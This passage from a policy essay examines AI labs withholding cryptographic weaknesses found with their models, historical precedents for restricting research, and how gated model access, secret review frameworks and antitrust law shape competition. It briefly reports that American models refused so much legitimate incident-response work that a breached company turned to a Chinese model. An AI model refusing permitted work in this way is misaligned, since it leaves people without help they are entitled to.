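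The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Those standards use different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, starting with the most critical systems.

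Anthropic had handled an earlier discovery differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had developed with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publication helped other researchers without exposing anybody's data.

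Withholding the December findings helps anyone whose systems still use the weak methods. It hinders defenders less than usual because the remedy is already public. A bank can begin moving to the new standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones, though it may struggle to decide which systems to move first. By contrast, maintainers cannot fix most software flaws until they know where the flaws are.

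The US government also benefits from secrecy. The National Security Agency protects American networks and breaks foreign codes, and a weakness that nobody else understands could help with either task. The statement does not indicate that the agency has used these findings. But the agency may benefit from secrecy for longer than the public does, so it should not decide alone when to end it.

Keeping a discovery secret is useful only until somebody else makes it, and the time that takes has varied widely. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973. American academics independently invented it four years later and named it RSA. IBM researchers knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret. Academics rediscovered it about 16 years later.

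The wait this time is probably closer to Cocks's four years, or shorter. Two companies found weaknesses, though not necessarily the same ones, apparently within a short period, and Chinese developers are perhaps a year behind. Every capable laboratory also now knows from the statement that there is something to find.

If an adversary has an even chance of finding the weakness in *m* years, and the chance per year is constant, the probability of discovery within *t* years is

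*P* = 1 − 2^(−*t*/*m*)

The companies need about seven months to finish their own migration, but the rest of the internet may need much longer. In 2022 the American government set 2035 as the target for migrating most of its systems. The table shows the chance that an adversary succeeds before a migration is finished, for migrations that take seven months and five years.

| Years for an even chance of rediscovery | Seven-month migration | Five-year migration |
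|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 97% |
| 4 | 10% | 58% |
| 16 | 2% | 19% |

Secrecy is therefore quite likely to protect Anthropic and OpenAI until they have switched, but much less likely to protect a hospital that takes five years to switch. It also does little for messages that a spy has already recorded. Switching doesn't protect those messages either, because the spy can keep the old copy and decrypt it once the method is known.

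### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed judging such cases by whether publishing the research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent the misuse. AI researchers had often taken their answer to this question from computer security, where disclosing a flaw usually prompts somebody to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that the same answer may not hold for AI.

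How much a published paper helps attackers depends on whether they would soon have learned the same thing anyway, and whether they can understand and apply what they read. Its value to defenders depends on how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight. There is no similar fix for human gullibility, so a paper on writing persuasive propaganda may help propagandists more than defenders, even if defenders read it carefully.

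The cryptographic findings fall between these cases because a fix exists but systems adopt it slowly. Publishing the findings now would help attackers immediately and defenders mostly in the long run, which is a reason to wait until the important systems have adopted the fix. Publishing a method for making a virus more contagious would be worse, because a vaccine may take years to develop and some people will never get it.

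A better training method makes every later model more capable, including models that defenders use, and gives the greatest benefit to whoever has the most chips. Unlike research that reveals a particular attack, it gives defenders nothing specific to guard against. Publishing it is dangerous mainly if it speeds up the whole field before safety research can keep up. Publishing methods for testing models, filtering dangerous requests or securing weights brings much more benefit for the risk, and a laboratory can often do so while keeping its training recipe to itself. It still needs to leave out details that would help someone get past the safeguards.

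### Three precedents

Scientists and governments have restricted research before, with mixed results.

| | Recombinant DNA | Cryptography | Gain-of-function research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they restricted | Certain experiments | Papers before publication | Work that could make viruses more dangerous |
| Who did it | Leading biologists | National Security Agency, with authors' consent | Virologists, then the US government |
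| How long | July 1974 to February 1975 | From 1981, fading over the decade | In several phases since 2012 |
| Result | Researchers complied, and safety rules replaced the pause | Few objections, and open research grew | Repeated changes and disputed definitions |

**Recombinant DNA.** In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One could spread antibiotic resistance or toxins to new bacteria. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have complied.

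About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous remained off limits. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded, and later relaxed them as evidence grew that most of the work was safer than scientists had feared. Nobody can tell whether the pause prevented an accident, but it showed that scientists could stop briefly without ending the field.

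This was easier than a pause in AI would be because the field was small, its leaders knew one another, few companies had money at stake, and everyone knew a meeting would follow within months. Anthropic's delay has a provisional end date, but its rivals have not agreed to pause with it.

**Cryptography.** In the late 1970s the National Security Agency worried that university research would help foreign governments protect their messages. The US Patent Office put secrecy orders on two inventions in 1978, including one by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and lifted both within months after protests. A study group set up by the American Council on Education then recommended a voluntary system. From 1981, authors could send papers to the agency before publication, and it could suggest changes that they were free to ignore. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought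 that even voluntary review threatened research.

The agency asked for changes to only a small number of papers. Open research flourished and later helped make online banking and shopping possible. It's hard to call this a success for prior review, because authors with truly alarming results could have chosen not to submit them. But it suggests that a stricter system might have held back useful research, since the field the agency originally feared later came to protect people's bank details.

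**Gain-of-function research.** In 2011 two teams showed how to make a deadly bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. A US advisory board first recommended that journals omit the key details, then reversed itself in 2012 after the teams revised their papers. Officials had found no practical way to share the details with everyone who legitimately needed them and no one else. Meanwhile, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which lasted a year.

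In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. It replaced the pause in December 2017 with a special review, which covered only a handful of projects in the following years. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they did. They missed the deadline. Funding rules do not bind privately funded or foreign laboratories, and virologists still disagree about which experiments count as dangerous gain-of-function research.

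The boundary problem would be worse in AI, where almost any improvement to a model could be called capability research. A rule against starting a specific training run would cause much less dispute about what it covers than a rule against "dangerous AI research."

### Free inquiry

Polanyi's defence of science as a self-governing community supports a strong objection to all these restrictions. Nobody can predict which line of work will produce the next important discovery, and officials who forbid one may never learn what it would have produced. A pause in AI research could also delay cures and safer technology.

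The objection is weakest against Anthropic's own measures. A 14-day wait before using one tool does not forbid any line of research, and researchers can pursue the same ideas with an older model. The objection is much stronger against a law that forbids publication. American courts rarely let the government block publication in advance, but an agency has much more freedom to attach conditions to its funding. A company may also keep its own methods secret.

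But a company's secrecy can restrict other people's research when the company also controls the tools. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening safeguards so that their models will not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Yet cryptographers come to trust a system because skilled people have tried to break it and failed. The joint statement makes this point and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the new safeguards also block university cryptographers, they will hinder the people whose work builds that trust. Verified researchers could get an exemption, as they do for other security work, but two companies would then decide who may study the subject with the best tools.

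### Errors that nobody can see

Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to catch mistakes. If a laboratory's training method taught models to conceal their reasoning, researchers elsewhere might notice the danger if the method were published, but could do nothing about it if they never saw the method. Readers of METR's report on Anthropic had a smaller version of this problem, because they could not examine the redacted parts.

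Even harmless secrets can cause lasting distrust. When the US government adopted the cipher DES in the 1970s, it did not explain how the designers had chosen the cipher's central tables. Critics suspected for years that the National Security Agency had planted a weakness in them. IBM revealed in 1994 that its designers had chosen the tables to resist an attack called differential cryptanalysis, and had kept quiet because explaining the choice would have revealed the attack.

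For some discoveries, a laboratory can prove its claim without explaining the method. If it can forge digital signatures, outsiders can send it a message of their own and ask for a forged signature, which anyone can check. A zero-knowledge proof, a technique that Goldwasser helped invent, can show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. These options work less well for a finding that cuts the computation needed for an attack a thousandfold but leaves the attack impractical. Even when a computer has checked a proof, an expert must confirm that the theorem describes the real system.

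Independent cryptographers could examine such findings in confidence. The companies could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their work now, as Anthropic already does for software flaws. And they could state what would lead them to disclose the findings, such as most major websites switching to the new standards or good evidence that somebody else has found the same weakness. Without such a condition, the weaknesses could stay secret long after everyone who needed protection had switched.

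## Effects on competition and on incumbent firms

Anthropic and OpenAI now hold cryptographic findings that no competitor or customer can see. Secrets, licences and places on early-access lists can all be worth money to those who have them, so gates affect competition as well as safety. They affect both the market in which a few developers compete to build frontier models and the markets in which banks, security companies and other businesses compete using models they buy. If Lantern's makers give the model to one security company but not to its rival, competition among model builders stays the same, but the rival may lose its customers.

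### Firms that build models

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Established firms, or incumbents, gain a lot from a rule that keeps newcomers out, so they organise to get it, while each customer loses too little to fight back. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator or a rule ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control.

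A rule can also favour incumbents unintentionally, because many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose a law costs every developer $20 million a year in tests, auditors and lawyers. A company with $20 billion in annual sales could recover that by raising its prices 0.1%, but one with $40 million would have to raise them 50%.

Legislators often use a size threshold to limit the burden on smaller firms. California's law on frontier developers, for example, applies its heavier duties only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

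| Yearly revenue | Cost if everyone must comply | Cost if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 50% | 0% |
| $490 million | 4.1% | 0% |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The threshold protects the smallest companies but penalizes those that grow just past it. A developer with a 10% profit margin earns $50 million just below the $500 million threshold. At $510 million in revenue, it would earn only $31 million after paying the new compliance cost, and it would need $700 million in revenue to earn $50 million again. A company that doubles its sales every year would reach that level in about six months. A slower-growing one has a reason to stay below the threshold or sell itself to an incumbent that already has compliance staff.

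Firms respond to such thresholds. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen reported in 2016 that France had far more firms with 49 employees than with 50, the size at which many extra labour law duties begin. A law can reduce this effect by phasing duties in, for instance by requiring a published safety plan at $500 million and an outside audit at $1 billion.

A threshold based on computation, by contrast, can cover a new company that has raised a lot of money but sold nothing. At the prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so the $20 million compliance cost adds a seventh. That is a real burden, but investors willing to fund the run would probably fund compliance too. At the frontier, training costs keep out far more firms than compliance costs do.

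Waiting for a review is harder on newcomers than on incumbents, which can keep selling their previous models in the meantime. A start-up with $90 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month uses up a sixth of its money during a three-month review.

Incumbents may also learn the rules sooner and help to write them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House framework and sent edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). An official said the administration was also engaging with "many more" companies. A developer that knows which skills the government will test can test for them during its next training run, while one that finds out months later may have to delay a finished model. Two Democratic senators have since asked officials about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret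 AI framework*).

### What early access is worth to users

A business with early access can do things its competitors cannot, and the benefit may last after they get access too. For example, a security company with a two-month head start on Lantern may win three-year contracts by using it to find flaws that rival tools miss.

*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a mathematical study of AI markets, describes the advantage with two quantities. The tier gap, *τ*, concerns the difference between the restricted model and the one on general sale. Partner exclusivity, *κ*, is the share of paying customers who cannot use the restricted model. If *τ* × *κ* is above zero, the restriction generates extra profits for as long as the provider withholds the model.

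Under these definitions, admitting more partners does little for everyone else. If Lantern's makers have 100,000 paying customers and admit 50 of them, *κ* is 0.9995. Admitting 200 lowers it only to 0.998. Releasing a nearly equal model to the public helps much more because it shrinks *τ* for everyone still excluded. Anthropic did this for most kinds of work when it released Fable 5, but the filters preserved the gap in security work, where its partners compete. A rival can also end the advantage by releasing an equivalent, whatever the original provider decides, and the formal model understates this limit on profits.

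The companies that build the models hand out most of this advantage. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also need a model developer's approval. Some may soon compete with that developer too, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own security products.

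The government has become another source of early access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* says trusted-partner status may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". RUSI points out that early-access arrangements with the US government can also benefit developers, by helping them win public contracts and keep competitors out.

### Users outside the United States

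RUSI expects the June suspension to encourage other countries to build their own models or rely on open-weight ones. Several such efforts were already under way. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open models. In Britain, a group of firms including BAE Systems and Babcock has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. These projects have many motives, and the suspension cannot have caused them all.

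A foreign government also cannot tell whether it will get early access in future. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that American allies outside the process would have to guess how the framework works. In October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Five Democratic senators discussed the commercial consequences in a letter of 3 August, published by Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026). They wrote that the share price of a Chinese laboratory under American trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June suspension. They also wrote that the company whose network OpenAI's models had broken into had to investigate with a Chinese model, because American ones refused too much of the work. The second example is more convincing because it involves a customer with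 an urgent need who used a Chinese model because of American misuse filters. A share price can rise for many reasons, and it reflects investors' expectations rather than sales.

### What the market figures show

The best available figures describe the market before the 2026 restrictions on frontier models. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, published in March 2026, used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to measure concentration among companies that sell access to language models. The index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. It fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly equivalent to going from two equal firms to five. Each major open release preceded price cuts by closed competitors.

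The paper concludes that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action has become less urgent. This is somewhat optimistic, since American merger guidelines treat any market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The paper also warns that only the richest customers may be able to afford the strongest models. Its figures are useful mainly as a baseline. If the index rises again after 2026, restrictions on access will be one possible cause, along with the rising cost of training runs.

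No published study appears to have compared security companies that received Mythos Preview with similar ones that did not. This would be difficult because Anthropic chose partners for their reach, and companies with wide reach were likely to win more contracts anyway. The most informative comparison would be between applicants who narrowly qualified and those who narrowly missed. For now, the claim that early access changes market share rests on theory and on how hard companies lobby for that access.

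### Evidence from other regulated fields

The European Union's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied how more than 27,000 leading websites used outside technology suppliers for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. Within a week of the law taking effect, the websites had cut their use of suppliers for European visitors by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both effects faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

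A second group, led by Rebecca Janssen, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the lost apps had few users, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out every other cause.

The result for websites applies fairly well to AI customers. A hospital unsure what a new rule requires will probably choose a supplier with a large legal department. The result for apps applies to small firms that build products on other companies' models, if a law covers them. It is much less relevant to frontier developers, who already need hundreds of millions of dollars to start.

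Research on occupational licensing is more relevant to credentials for users. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared workers on either side of state borders where only one state required a licence for an occupation, and found that licensing reduced the number of people in the occupation by 17% to 27%. Chiara Farronato and colleagues found that, in an online marketplace for home repairs, stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. Licensing can have better results in more dangerous work. Mark Anderson and colleagues estimated that early twentieth-century laws requiring American midwives to hold a licence reduced maternal deaths by 6% to 7%.

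Together these studies suggest that requiring credentials for AI would probably reduce the number of users and raise prices, and that this loss is worthwhile mainly where mistakes are deadly. But a plumber's licence protects the plumber's customers, who can also read reviews, while a credential for Lantern protects strangers whom its user might attack and who have no say in who gets it.

Drug approval is the closest parallel to licensing each AI model. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that a new drug works, in addition to evidence that it is safe. Sam Peltzman reported in 1973 that the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. The law did not cause the whole decline. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found that new drugs per dollar of research fell sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also threefold in Britain, which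 had no such law until later. The surviving companies adapted, and today many small biotechnology firms discover drugs and sell them to large firms that know how to run trials. Licensing AI models could likewise turn independent challengers into suppliers for the incumbents.

A six-month review would take up a small part of a drug's profitable life, but perhaps all of an AI model's. A patent protects an approved drug from copies for years, while competitors often match a new model in months.

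### The charge of regulatory capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies that call for regulation often play a decisive part in writing it, and so "convert public fears into private moats". It considers AI especially vulnerable to this because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the blogger Rod Trent (2026) applies the argument to Anthropic. Trent describes a loop in which the company releases the most capable model it can, publishes a report on how dangerous such models are, and then demands rules that only a few laboratories can afford. Audits, incident deadlines and government power over releases, Trent argues, favour firms with more staff, more lawyers and better connections. Trent also says that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in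 the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The post is polemical, but it accepts that AI agents able to write and spread attacks are a real security problem, and objects that the proposed remedy always relies on the firms that are already ahead.

In an open letter in July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies warned against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, which they expected to weaken competition and send users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). A small developer of open models cannot meet a rule that requires it to cut off users or fix filters after release. If regulators write the rules with hosted access in mind, they may in effect ban these challengers' business model.

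The secret August framework strengthens the case. A September letter led by ARI, and signed by groups ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer organisation Public Citizen, argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and could enable capture. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left such companies out of the discussions, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the document. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports that people in the industry feared that firms without a briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) also argues that incumbents benefit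 from having read the rules when others have not.

In its strongest form, the charge applies even if everyone involved is honest. Leading developers can sincerely believe their models are dangerous, give officials their best advice, and recommend the precautions they already take, and the resulting rules will still suit their size, technology and schedule. Companies that were not consulted must then meet a standard designed around their competitors. Because the standard is secret, no outsider can show that a cheaper one would have protected the public equally well.

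### How the gates have treated the leaders

The events of 2026 only partly fit this account. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the framework, who said it concentrates on the leading products of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempts open-weight models. Incumbents therefore have the heaviest duties. Critics can answer that a heavy duty may still cost an incumbent less, relative to its size, than a light duty costs a newcomer, but a newcomer whose model is below the threshold has no duty under this framework.

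Gates have also directly hurt the firms that are supposed to benefit from them, which suggests that the industry has not captured its regulator. Anthropic lost its two newest models for 18 days in June while its rivals kept selling theirs. OpenAI gave up the open launch of GPT-5.6 planned for 26 June and received approval for a broad launch only in July, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

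These episodes support the worry that the government could favour one incumbent over another, and count against the idea that the incumbents together control the government. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model and lets a rival's go ahead, perhaps a rival in which the president's family has invested. RUSI fears that if laboratories negotiate with Washington one at a time, without a common standard, officials will be able to shape what they sell.

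The exemption for open models can help challengers, but how much depends on how they catch up. Suppose an open-weight developer usually matches a hosted model 90 days after it goes on sale. If a government preview delays the hosted model by 30 days and the challenger works independently, the gap shrinks to 60 days. If the challenger trains on the hosted model's answers, it also has to wait for the release, and the gap stays at 90 days.

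Large companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Amazon also publish open-weight models, and TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reports that OpenAI signed the July letter too. The exemption partly weakens the complaint about secrecy, because a developer that publishes its weights does not need to know the rules of a review it will never face. But that developer has only anonymous reports of the exemption to rely on, and officials could change an unpublished exemption without telling anyone.

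### Whether motive matters

A company can profit from a rule or a restricted preview and still be right about the danger. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed their legal competition. We cannot judge from the bootleggers' profits whether Sunday drinking was harmful.

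Motive matters more when outsiders cannot check a company's claims. A company's interests are also a reason to examine the details of a proposal, because two rules can give the same protection but have very different effects on rivals. A company that wants only the protection should be willing to accept the version that helps it less.

Opponents of regulation have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, so it gains when more people run them. The Trump administration has offered conflicting explanations of the leading companies' motives. In September the president asked why they would call for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". In October the administration called their request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Each view could be true of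 different proposals, so it is more useful to judge each proposal by its likely effects than to guess at its sponsors' motives.

### Remedies

Publishing the criteria would probably do the most for competition for the least money. Some evidence comes from Ariel Stern's study of high-risk medical devices, which found that the first company to bring a new type of device to the American regulator waited 34% longer for approval, or about seven months more, than the companies that followed it. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference, but approval became meaningfully faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines. Small firms were also less likely to go first. Clear criteria therefore help newcomers most, since they lack contacts at the regulator who can explain the rules.

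A time limit on official reviews protects a start-up from running out of money while it waits for approval, but if a model can go on sale once the limit expires, an understaffed office will let some models through unexamined. A reasonable compromise would let the developer proceed at the deadline unless officials give written reasons for an extension, and would require a court or a senior official to review any second extension.

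Appeals matter to competition only if they are quick. Anthropic's suspension ended after 18 days, before most courts would have ruled. The senators asked the administration to explain how it would give companies notice, let them submit technical evidence, protect their trade secrets and reconsider its decisions. The Center for American Progress also proposes access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. A large company can survive a long appeal that would ruin a small one, so a hearing within a few days of an emergency order would help newcomers more than a full trial a year later.

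Equal terms would make it harder for officials to use a gate against a firm they disliked. The senators asked for "consistent, risk-based treatment across developers with comparable capabilities". Under such terms, an order suspending Lantern for a certain ability would have to cover every hosted model that showed the same ability in the same test. Officials would have to compare the models before acting, or soon afterwards in an emergency.

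Whether the government reviews developers or individual models also affects competition. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) recommended in May that it select developers, because today's systems get their abilities from models, surrounding software and computing power together. This would spare small companies from review and save incumbents from arguing over every update. But it could miss a newcomer whose first model is unusually dangerous, so the government would also need to review any developer whose model shows dangerous abilities in tests.

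Shared testing facilities can turn a fixed cost into one that grows with a company's size. Suppose a realistic cyber range for testing models' hacking skills costs $10 million a year to run. A developer with $40 million in annual revenue would spend a quarter of that on its own range. If all developers shared one range and paid in proportion to their revenue, and the industry earned $60 billion a year, the same developer would pay about $7,000. But every developer would then share the range's blind spots, so some independent testing should continue. The largest contributors also should not control the range's board.

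When more businesses qualify for early access than a programme can safely admit, allocating places by lottery would be fairer than letting businesses lobby for them. A lottery would also create comparable groups of businesses with and without early access, so economists could measure what it is worth.

### When competitors agree to slow down together

All the remedies above assume that rival firms keep competing, but some of those firms' leaders want permission to compete less. In his September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government to help companies discuss slowing down, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

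Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in California on behalf of all paying customers. They claim that an agreement to slow down reduces what customers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs object to rivals replacing competition with a private agreement, but not to a company slowing down alone or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

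The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do.

| Agreement among rivals | Effect on competition | Likely legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of break-ins and failed filters | Small, if they leave out prices and launch plans | Low |
| Adopt common safety tests | Can exclude newcomers if incumbents write the tests | Moderate |
| Limit how fast their models improve | Directly reduces what customers can buy | High |
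| Ask Congress to impose a limit | None unless Congress acts | Very low |

Courts judge most cooperation between competitors by weighing its benefits for competition against its harms. Safety benefits are hard to count under that test. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. A company defending an agreement to limit the pace of AI development would have to make a very similar argument.

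Officials and politicians have shown little sympathy for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while also lobbying for new regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, who has proposed strict rules for AI developers, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes another structure for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin such talks.

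The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from antitrust experts of differing politics. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special antitrust exemption, and one noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But many wanted guidance from the agencies, for example through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not report how many people answered, so the answers show a range of expert opinion but not how common each view is.

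A letter could make it safer to share incident reports and common tests, and the department can choose to work quickly. During the Covid-19 pandemic it promised answers within seven days. But a letter states only the department's intentions and does not stop customers from suing. The White House Accord commits its signatories to agree on standards but offers no clear protection either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

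A law that set the same speed limit for every developer would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. It would also bind firms that never joined the talks. If Congress wanted only to encourage safety talks, it could copy an existing law on joint research, which lets companies that register a project with the government face claims for only actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. Customers could still sue over a sham agreement, but a company that shared a warning in good faith would risk much less.
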